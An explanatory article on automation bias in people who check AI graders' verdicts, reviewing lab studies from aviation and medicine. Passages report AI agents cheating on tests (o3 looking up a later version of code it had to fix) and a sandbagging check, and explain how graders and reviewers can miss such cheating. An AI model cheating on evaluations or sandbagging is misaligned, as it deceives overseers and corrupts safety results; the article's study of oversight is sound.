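# Automation bias in human review of AI-assisted evaluation results

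## What is automation bias, and where can it enter the review of AI evaluations?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Psychologists first studied it mainly among pilots, and later among doctors, air-traffic controllers and others who work with a machine that is usually right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an issue brief from Georgetown University, describes the same tendency in users of AI, who may favour a system's output "even in the face of contradictory information".

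Automation bias can now affect the testing of AI systems. Language models grade much of the output of other language models, because there is too much for people to grade, and people then check the grades. The check is useful only if those people still look for evidence against the grade they have just seen and give it due weight.

### How a model-graded evaluation works

An evaluation starts with a set of tasks, such as exam questions, software bugs to repair, or requests that a safe system should refuse. The system under test produces an output for each task. A second model, the grader (many papers call it an "LLM judge", for large language model), receives the task, the output and usually a rubric, which is a written description of what counts as good or bad. The grader returns a verdict, which can be a score, a label, or a pass or fail. Often it also writes a rationale, the stated reasons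 for the verdict. The evaluators combine the verdicts into the figure they publish, and a person, the reviewer, checks some or all of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety testing document released with the model, contains an example. To measure how often GPT-5 makes false statements, OpenAI took prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations and passed the model's responses to a grader with web access, which extracted factual claims and identified minor and major errors. OpenAI used these verdicts to report that the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a hallucination rate (the share of factual claims containing an error) 65% below that of its predecessor, o3. As a check, people assessed the extracted claims independently and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand, found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people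 had, and took this as a reason to trust the grader.

OpenAI used o3 itself to grade responses to a further set of factual questions. The model first listed every relevant factual claim in a response. Separate instances of o3 then looked up the claims on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure.

Agents work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, so they leave a long transcript rather than a short answer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, built a grading system to find agents that had cheated on its tests. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three graders each receive the transcript, notes on the task that include the original score and the intended solution, and a rubric that lists kinds of cheating with examples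 of what to count and what to leave out. Each grader returns the categories that apply, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the confidences and reports the cases that reach 5 or more.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* argues for using models to review transcripts partly because they save time and partly because spot checks may miss rare behaviour. On a test of 498 real software bugs, CAISI found two instances in which o3 had looked up a later version of the code it was supposed to repair. A person who read 50 of the 498 transcripts at random would have missed both about four times in five.

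### What the reviewer sees

Human checks take four common forms. They differ mainly in what is on the screen when the reviewer forms an opinion.

In the most familiar arrangement, the reviewer sees the task, the output and the grader's verdict, perhaps with its rationale, and corrects the verdicts that look wrong. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay from the University of New Hampshire, points out that developers often feed these corrections back to the grader as examples to learn from, so that if the grader's verdict swayed the correction, the grader is partly learning from its own verdicts.

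A blind rating is one that the reviewer makes without having seen the verdict. The reviewer has the task, the output and the rubric, usually for a sample of the items. This keeps the rating independent, but according to the same essay, it leaves the reviewer with the hard job of summing up a long response against a complex rubric in a single number, without help. Two people will read the rubric differently. People also revise their criteria as they go, a pattern that Shankar and colleagues (2024) named "criteria drift". A disagreement between a blind rating and a verdict is therefore not necessarily the grader's mistake. When OpenAI inspected its 75%, it found that the people had often been the ones who missed something.

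That inspection was a third form of check, the settling of disagreements, in which the reviewer receives only items on which two labels differ. The labels may come from a person and a grader or from two graders, and the reviewer normally sees both. It matters a good deal whether the reviewer knows which label is the machine's, but OpenAI does not state whether its inspectors knew. The reviewer never sees items on which the labels agree, so a mistake shared by both labels stays in the results. CAISI has used disagreements between its graders to find borderline cases and rewrite the unclear rules behind them.

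Finally, the reviewer may look only at items that the grader has flagged. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a check of this kind in a test for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging, and separately for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses wherever the first score was above 1 or the second above 3. These covered twenty transcripts or parts of transcripts, and the researcher judged one to show genuine sandbagging-related behaviour. In such a check, the reviewer sees the flag before the evidence. If the grader also returns message numbers, as CAISI's graders do to help the people checking them, the reviewer starts reading at a place the grader has chosen.

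### Commission errors and omission errors

Research on automation bias distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong automated verdict even though other available information contradicts it, such as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning while every other instrument reads normal. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, such as when a pilot overlooks a failing engine because no warning came on.

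Both errors can occur in grading. A reviewer makes a commission error if the grader passes an answer that gives the wrong year for a treaty and the reviewer confirms the pass, even with the correct source text open on the same screen. An omission error occurs if an agent cheats, the grader raises no flag, and nobody opens the transcript. A wrong pass can lead to either error, depending on the procedure. If the reviewer opens every item, the pass is a verdict to accept or reject, so accepting it is a commission error. If passed items drop out of the queue, nothing prompts the reviewer to check them, so missing the mistake is an omission error.

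Omission errors in grading can result from a reviewer's inattention or from the review procedure itself. A reviewer who could open unflagged items but stops doing so because the grader seems reliable shows automation bias in the ordinary sense. This does not apply to a reviewer whose instructions cover only flagged items, because that reviewer never decides whether to check the rest. The effect on the published result is the same in both cases.

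The Claude Mythos Preview test illustrates the difference. The researcher accepted only one in twenty flags as genuine sandbagging, so there is little sign of commission errors. The test provides no information about omission errors, because the procedure sent none of the other 980 or so transcripts to a person. If the model had underperformed without leaving a trace that the grader could detect, the transcript would be among those. Anthropic's low thresholds reduce this risk but produce more false alarms. CAISI made a similar trade-off when it began with deliberately "overzealous" graders, because people can discard a false alarm but cannot recover a case that never reaches them. Even after people had validated every instance of successful cheating in its report, CAISI warned that the graders could have missed other instances.

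OpenAI's check on its factuality grader has a smaller gap of the same type. People assessed only the claims that the grader had extracted, so any false statement it failed to extract went unreviewed and could not lower the 75%.

There is no obvious reason to expect professional evaluators to be immune to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that it affects experts as well as novices and leads to errors of both omission and commission.

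### Related biases, and the difference between a bias and a bad result

Anchoring is the influence of a value seen first on a later judgment. The value need not come from a machine, and the person need not trust it. A reviewer who would have given an essay 5 out of 10 shows anchoring if they see the grader's 8, read the essay carefully and settle on 7. In the purest case of automation bias, the reviewer would accept the 8 without assessing the essay.

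Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or favour information that fits what one already believes. A reviewer with this bias still searches for evidence, but unevenly. If told that an answer fails for poor sourcing, they go through the footnotes until they find a weak one, and pay less attention to the twelve good ones. A visible verdict can trigger all three biases at once, and reviewers' final labels alone are not enough to tell which of them was involved. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call the combined outcome the "rubber-stamp effect" in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a paper on the evaluation of search systems. They add that fatigue and repetition make it worse, as checking turns into passive agreement.

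Models can be affected too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports experiments on agentic graders, which are models that can inspect the underlying evidence themselves. A false claim from an earlier screening step could still change their verdicts, so replacing the human reviewer with a second model does not necessarily solve the problem. The experiments also showed that suppressing the changes caused by such cues could remove helpful corrections.

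Automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias describe how a person reaches a judgment, while over-reliance and under-reliance describe how the judgment turns out. Over-reliance means following a wrong verdict and so doing worse than one would have done alone. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct verdict. To establish over-reliance, one has to know or estimate what the reviewer would have decided without the grader, and most evaluation reports don't include the information needed to do this. Following a machine is not in itself a mistake. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time and adopts every verdict of a grader that is right 90% of the time will get better results overall. The harm is in the items that the grader gets wrong and the reviewer would have judged correctly alone.

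### A thousand answers and a hundred wrong verdicts

Suppose a system under test has answered 1,000 questions, and a grader has marked each answer pass or fail. The grader marked 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, but nobody knows which. A reviewer who can see the grader's verdicts goes through all 1,000 answers and accepts or reverses each verdict. Accepting a wrong verdict despite contrary evidence in the answer is a commission error. Reversing a correct verdict is under-reliance.

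Evaluators commonly defend a grader by reporting how often the reviewer agreed with it. The agreement rates below are for four reviewers of the same verdicts.

| What the reviewer does | Wrong verdicts reversed (of 100) | Right verdicts reversed (of 900) | Agreement with the grader | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every answer correctly | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Catches half of the wrong verdicts | 50 | 0 | 95% | 50 |
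| Catches none, and reverses 50 right ones | 0 | 50 | 95% | 150 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 |

The best reviewer has the lowest agreement with the grader, and the reviewer who did nothing has the highest, at 100%. That reviewer's agreement would still be 100% if the grader had marked 400 answers wrongly instead of 100, so it gives no information about the grader. Two reviewers have 95% agreement, but one leaves 50 errors and the other leaves 150. OpenAI's 75% is lower than these figures but more informative, because the people who produced it made their assessments independently.

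Even when reviewers work independently, agreement rates and totals can be misleading. Suppose 900 of the answers are good and 100 are bad, and the grader passes all 1,000. A flawless reviewer working blind would agree with 90% of the verdicts, although the grader had not found a single bad answer. If the grader instead passes 50 bad answers and fails 50 good ones, the overall pass rate is exactly right but 100 verdicts are wrong. Dietz and colleagues cite a case from research on conversational systems in which two sets of labels ranked the systems in the same order, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the measure. They recommend measuring agreement item by item as well as on the totals.

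In a real evaluation, nobody has the first column of the table. The evaluator can count 50 reversals but cannot tell from the count which were corrections and which were new mistakes, and does not know how many wrong verdicts went through. One way to estimate that missing number is to use seeded errors, which are items with known wrong verdicts placed among the others to test whether reviewers catch them. Dietz and colleagues propose making these items by flipping labels at random, and treating a failure to notice them as a sign that the reviewers have stopped checking.

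## What have laboratory experiments shown about automation bias?

In laboratory experiments on automation bias, the experimenter decides in advance when the automated aid will fail, much as with seeded errors, and so knows which failures people caught. Many experiments also include people who do the same task without the aid, which shows what the aid changed. Since 2025 the aid has often been a language model, which makes the experiments more like checking an AI grader.

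### How an aid can raise the total and still cause errors

In *Automation*, the final report of a NASA research project, Skitka compared 40 students who had an automated aid with 40 who did not. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Steering took most of their attention, because they had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to watch gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events. Students with the aid normally saw a message that announced the event and recommended a response, but the aid gave no message for six events and, for six others, recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted.

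Skitka had warned the students that the aid could fail to announce events or give wrong directives, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Students with the aid still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one of them followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six. However, the aided students handled more events correctly in total, 88.67 against 83.68 for the students without the aid.

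| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Gave no message | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

(The figure of about 6 is what remains when the other unaided scores are subtracted from the total.)

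Both results can be true because the aid was right so often. Each correct message added about 0.13 of a correct response on average, and each failure removed about 0.5. A failure therefore did roughly four times as much harm as a correct message did good, but correct messages outnumbered failures by more than seven to one. If the students had behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work that gives a similar threshold, according to which an aid that is right less than 70% to 75% of the time may be worse than no aid.

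In an evaluation, too, showing reviewers the grader's verdicts could make their labels more accurate overall but leave the remaining errors concentrated on the items the grader got wrong. If the grader scores long answers too high, the reviewed scores for those answers will also be too high, whereas unaided raters' mistakes won't necessarily favor long answers.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated it. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes it as common for people to underestimate an imperfect aid and still rely on it, to save effort for other tasks. Skitka's experiment gives little evidence of such a saving, since students with the aid steered no better than those without it and thought the task just as difficult.

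Opinions about the aid did make some difference. Students who thought that it gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66. These figures come from 39 people who answered a questionnaire after the flights, so the attitude may have followed from the behaviour. Skitka's discussion departs from the report's own results in two places. It describes the link between perceived reliability and errors the wrong way round, and it gives the aided students' success rate on the unannounced events as 65%, when the means give 59%. (The share of wrong directives that they followed was 65%.)

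The experiment cannot show whether a student who followed a wrong directive failed to look at the gauges or looked and discounted them. Skitka examined this question in later studies with written scenarios.

### Workload, steady reliability and rare failures

Researchers call it complacency when people monitor an automated system less closely than it requires. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether complacency depends on how steadily the system performs. Their 24 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four meters for faults, which occurred sixteen times in each ten-minute block. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted from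 the centre of its scale.

For half of the participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 of 16 for some of them and 9 of 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The two halves did about equally well in the first block. In every later block, the people whose computer varied caught significantly more of the faults that the computer missed. After the fourth block they were catching more than 80% of these, while the people with a steady computer stayed at a low level. In the last twenty minutes, the computer detected no faults. The people used to a steady computer then improved but did not catch up with the others.

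In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported an experiment with 40 participants, who caught 33% of the computer's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The gap appeared after about twenty minutes.

In the 1992 experiment, when the computer's reliability was constant, its level made surprisingly little difference to how watchful people were. People whose computer always missed 7 of 16 faults were no more watchful than people whose computer always missed 2. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of constant reliability from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". According to this idea, people form an opinion of a device when they first use it, and each similar encounter strengthens that opinion. If the device keeps changing, the opinion doesn't become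 fixed. The experiment measured how many faults people caught, not what they thought of the computer, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Workload was just as important. When the 1993 participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer was steady. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* accordingly gives attention the central role in both complacency and automation bias. The 1992 participants seem less careless than the word "complacency" suggests, because the experimenters had told them to focus on steering and fuel since a computer would handle the meters. The experimenters had also told them to supervise the computer, but looking mostly at the manual tasks was a reasonable way to follow those instructions.

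An experiment on electronic prescribing suggests that automation bias also occurs when people have no joystick to operate, as is usually the case for someone reviewing a grader's verdicts. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The software gave a correct alert in three cases and no alerts in another three. In the remaining three, it missed the unsafe medicine and warned against a safe one. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and had been told to double-check every alert and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

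Without alerts, the students missed the unsafe medicine in 49% of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%, and incorrect ones raised it to 78%. A false alert also led students to leave out the safe medicine in 64% of cases, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. Neither longer case descriptions nor interrupting students halfway through made a difference. The rise from 49% to 78% may have more than one cause, because every case with a missing warning also contained a false one. Students who had just removed the wrongly flagged medicine may have felt that they had solved the patient's problem.

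Many researchers had believed that automation bias required several competing tasks, but the students had only one. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of verifying the aid may be what matters, although their own longer cases did not increase the bias. In the flight simulation, a glance at the meter shows whether the computer has missed a fault. Checking a prescription means opening the reference, finding the medicine and comparing the entry with the patient's history. A reviewer can accept a grader's verdict with one click, but confirming that an agent solved a task can mean reading hundreds of messages, so reviewing a grader is much more like prescribing than like watching a meter.

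There is less evidence on rare failures. Parasuraman and colleagues found no difference between a computer that caught a constant 56% of faults and one that caught a constant 88%. They suspected that complacency could still be a problem at 99% or higher, but did not test this. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with an almost perfect aid in *Near-Perfect Automation* and concluded that designers of high-stakes systems need to reconsider the human operator's role.

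Rare failures may do harm partly because people go for long stretches without a reminder that the AI can fail. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail visibly, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. People readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling confident about their work. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The interviews did not establish whether such alertness lasts beyond the failure that caused it.

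Reviewers usually aren't told when a verdict they accepted was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with a language model, and could then change their answers. The experimenters instructed some models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to tell the models apart, and the truthful model persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the false one. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. However,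 these models argued their case in conversation and were much more persuasive than a bare hint naming the answer, which is closer to a one-word verdict.

The experiments suggest that a reviewer would miss many of the errors made by a grader that is steadily right 95% of the time. The reviewer sees about nineteen correct verdicts for every wrong one and gets no feedback after missing an error. Checking is also slow, and more items are waiting. If the reviewer caught wrong verdicts at the same rate as the 1993 participants whose computer's reliability stayed constant, and never reversed a correct one, a review of 1,000 verdicts would correct about 17 of the 50 errors and raise accuracy from 95% to 96.7%. This is only an illustration, because the rate comes from people who were watching pointers while they steered. Reviewers also have an advantage over those participants, because looking for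 errors is their main job.

### Does expertise protect?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Results from more recent experiments in medicine are more mixed, with experience often reducing the bias and occasionally seeming to remove it.

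*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested categories from BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting what a mammogram shows. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

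The most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, but still gave the wrong category more than half the time. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm, since it also includes any help the radiologists got from the right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures do not carry over directly to practice, because there was no real AI system and the suggestions were wrong unusually often. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which may also have encouraged trust, much as a grader's good performance in the pilot phase of an evaluation does.

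Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans. Working alone, the inexperienced readers rated a set of scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When software falsely marked aneurysms on those scans, this fell to 7 of 30. The number of unremarkable ratings fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. With so few readers, the experiment cannot rule out a small effect on the very experienced group, but the contrast with the inexperienced readers is large.

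*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar contrast among radiology residents (doctors in specialist training), who saw a language model's risk estimates beside each case. Misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases. Advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, did about as well with misleading estimates as with correct ones. Even with correct estimates, early-stage residents gave the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of malignant cases, so some of their errors came from a lack of skill. Wrong advice does the most damage to people who have no firm opinion of their own.

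Knowing about AI seems to be a poor substitute for that skill. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without advice, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but not whether the physicians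 would have done better alone.

For a reviewer of AI evaluations, the relevant expertise is the ability to grade the item without help. A software engineer may resemble the experienced radiologists when checking a verdict on a bug fix, and the early-stage residents when the next item is an organic chemistry question. Years of experience with language models do not make up for missing subject knowledge. The problem grows as the systems under test improve, because the available reviewers can judge fewer of the items on their own.

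### Experiments that found less bias

Some recent experiments report that professionals resist wrong advice well. How strong this evidence is depends a good deal on what the researchers counted.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without the predictions of an image-analysis model. In 32 of the 5,264 observations with AI assistance (0.6%), accuracy fell after the pathologist saw the prediction. In 12 of those 32 (0.2% of the total), the pathologist had adopted a wrong prediction. Pathologists could make this error only in the 120 observations where the model was wrong, and they made it in 10% of those. The rate would be higher still if it excluded cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway.

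Even so, 10% is far below the 64% of false alerts that misled the medical students. It also counts against the prediction above, which implies that the pathologists should have been at their most complacent because the model was wrong only about once in 44 observations. Perhaps it helped that they were professionals with the evidence in front of them. Someone reviewing a grader's results has the evidence too, but often as a long text that takes much more time to examine.

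Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often physicians resisted a language model's wrong answers. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the model's answer with its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Physicians who had been right kept their answer in 64.6% of the cases where the model was wrong. Chanda and colleagues conclude that reliance was "discriminating", and that automation bias would have brought this figure close to zero.

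That is a demanding standard for automation bias. Skitka's students would not meet it either, since they resisted about 35% of the wrong directives. Comparing the rates is more informative. The physicians were clearly less susceptible than the students, who followed about 65% of the wrong directives, but they still gave up a right answer about 35% of the time when the model contradicted it. They did so more often when the model's sources seemed to support the wrong answer. Unlike most reviewers of a grader, the physicians had also recorded their own answer before seeing the model's, which may have made them readier to defend their own.

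People can adopt wrong answers from a model without becoming less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 questions about which the model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the model's answers made people much more accurate on the 46 and brought no meaningful gain on the 76, where they adopted the wrong answer more often than not. Many of them would presumably have got these hard questions wrong by themselves. If so, they showed automation bias but not over-reliance, because following the model made them no less accurate. This is still a problem for a team that sends an AI grader's least confident verdicts to people, because the team most needs independent opinions on those items, and showing people the verdict makes their opinions less independent.

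Advice can also affect people's answers in ways that a count of right and wrong labels does not show. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people who could consult a language model with people who could not. Although the advice was usually wrong, access to it almost eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer. When participants with access were paid for accuracy, they consulted and followed the model less and gave better answers, but they were still far less willing to withhold one than people without access. The pattern held across the studies, including one in which the advice appeared automatically, as a verdict does on a reviewer's screen. Many rubrics let reviewers mark an item as unclear, and evaluators use those marks to find ambiguous questions and badly written rules. If a visible verdict has the same effect on reviewers, they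 will leave fewer such marks, and the set of questions will look clearer than it is.

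## Do reviewers fail to look for contrary evidence, or see it and discount it?

There are two main explanations for why students in the flight simulation followed directives that the gauges or the map contradicted. The early-stopping explanation is that people treat the automated cue as the answer and stop looking, so they never see the contrary evidence. The discounting explanation is that they see the evidence but give it too little weight because it contradicts the cue.

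If people stop looking for contrary evidence too early, the bias should disappear when an experimenter shows them that evidence, and a record of what they open should show that they left relevant information unopened before making errors. If they see the evidence but discount it, the bias should persist even when the experimenter shows it to them, and the record should show that they opened everything and still decided wrongly.

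The answer affects what an evaluation team should change. Displaying the source text next to the grader's verdict would help reviewers who stop looking early, but would do little for those who read the source text and dismiss it. Skitka thought a remedy for discounting would be "very, very difficult if not impossible to construct".

### When is it reasonable to keep the verdict?

A reviewer who keeps a wrong verdict is not necessarily biased, because the grader's record is evidence too. Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time. Before the reviewer checks anything, the odds that a given verdict is right are 9:1. The reviewer then finds evidence against the verdict, such as a date in the answer that does not match the source. If such evidence is five times as common when the verdict is wrong as when it is right, the odds fall to 9:5, which still favors the verdict.

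The verdict still has a 64% chance of being right, so the reviewer should keep it. About a third of the verdicts kept this way will be wrong, but overturning them all would cause more errors. If the reviewer finds a second, independent piece of contrary evidence of the same strength, the odds that the verdict is right fall to 9:25, or about 26%, and the reviewer should overturn it.

A reviewer who discounts contrary evidence might give each finding half its proper weight. Weights of evidence add on a logarithmic scale (log-odds), so halving the weight of a finding with a factor of 5 reduces that factor to its square root, about 2.24. Two such findings multiply to 5, which leaves the reviewer at odds of 9:5 in favor of the verdict, so they keep it and would need a third finding to change their mind.

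| What the reviewer does with the two findings | Final odds that the verdict is right | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Finds both and gives them full weight | 9:25 | Overturns it |
| Finds one and stops looking | 9:5 | Keeps it |
| Opens both but takes in only one | 9:5 | Keeps it |
| Finds both and gives them half weight | 9:5 | Keeps it |

Three failures lead to the same decision with the same confidence, so an experimenter can tell which one occurred only by controlling what people see or recording what they open.

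The calculation works only if the findings are independent, so two web pages that copied the same source count as one finding. The starting odds also have to fit the type of item. A grader that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time on long answers, so the starting odds that its verdict on a long answer is correct are 3:2. One contrary finding of strength 5 changes those odds to 3:10, which is enough to overturn the verdict.

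### Skitka's scenarios, with both sources in plain view

Skitka tested the two explanations by removing the need to search. Students read about an emergency in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, then answered questions to confirm they understood what each source recommended. They then made a series of choices, and for each one Skitka told them how reliable both sources were.

In the airplane scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke in flight. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off. According to the gauges, engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the scenario, which covered every combination of computer reliability (50%, 80% or 90%), gauge reliability (the same three levels) and distance to an airport (near or far). Skitka scored each choice as +1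 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so students with no preference would average zero.

The average was 0.01. Most students followed the more reliable source, whether the airport was near or far. When the sources were equally reliable, they leaned slightly toward the computer, but the difference could have been due to chance. The average was −0.01 among 69 students who read about a car that might be overheating, and 0.04 among 61 who read about a nuclear reactor.

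In the airplane scenario, the average score of zero concealed opposite preferences. The students' individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka took as a sign that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges. The study's design suggests that many students may just have had a habit for breaking ties, which is much less worrying than a preference that overrides the evidence. The two sources were equally reliable in 6 of the 18 choices, so a student who otherwise always followed the more reliable source would score 0.33 by siding with the computer in every tie, or −0.33 by siding with the gauges. Skitka also looked for personality traits that might explain the preferences, but found only weak correlations of about 0.26, with a different trait in each scenario.

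Skitka also used the car and reactor scenarios to test whether people prefer action to inaction. In the flight simulation, the computer usually recommended doing something while the gauges implied that nothing was needed, so students who seemed to trust the computer may only have wanted to act. To separate these explanations, Skitka had the computer raise the alarm for half of the students and the gauges raise it for the other half.

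Students tended to follow whichever source called for action. In the reactor scenario, their average score was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one, which means they chose to shut the reactor down a little over two-thirds of the time in both cases. The preference was stronger when a missed fault could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students preferred to stop in a safe neighborhood, but not where stopping was dangerous.

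Skitka describes this preference as a bias because people sometimes acted on the less reliable source, but it may also be good judgment. An unnecessary shutdown costs money and cuts off electricity for some hours, while a missed fault can harm people, so it makes sense to require less evidence for a shutdown. In an evaluation, reviewers have to act on a flag from the grader but not on a pass. If they resemble these students, they will readily accept doubtful flags when a false alarm does little harm, which would look like trust in the grader.

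Skitka concluded that the scenarios support early stopping. People didn't discount contrary evidence when it was as visible as the computer's message, so the students in the flight simulation had probably failed to check the gauges. This is good evidence that people don't give a source extra credit just because it is a computer. It is weaker evidence against discounting in general, because the students in the scenarios only had to compare two percentages that Skitka had given them. A reviewer who finds an odd command in an agent's transcript has to interpret it as either cheating or a clumsy but honest step. The grader's verdict could affect that decision even if the reviewer has no general preference for machines.

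### Records of what people opened

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied people who had to search for the evidence themselves. The participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system while doing two smaller tasks. When a part failed, an automated aid sounded an alarm and named the fault, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor. The participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and then appeared for only ten seconds. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings were needed to check each diagnosis, so they could tell from the record of clicks whether someone who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened the readings that contradicted it.

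Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, analyzed 23 participants, all of whom had been told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid misdiagnosed the last of 14 faults, and 74% of the participants accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of those, 80% had not opened all the readings they needed to check it, while 20% had. During the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, participants who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later missed it. These results fit early stopping well and suggest that it was a habit people had formed before the aid made a mistake.

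A larger experiment, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), gave a different result. It compared 42 participants who had an aid with 14 who did not. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 participants accepted. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 people without an aid got it right. Of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it.

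Both results can be right, because the participants in the later experiment were much more thorough. They opened about 94% of the necessary readings while the aid was working correctly, whereas those in the earlier experiment opened about 60% of the relevant ones. With so few readings left unopened, gaps in the search can explain only some of the errors in the later experiment. Those participants still checked a little less when checking took more work, completing 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex.

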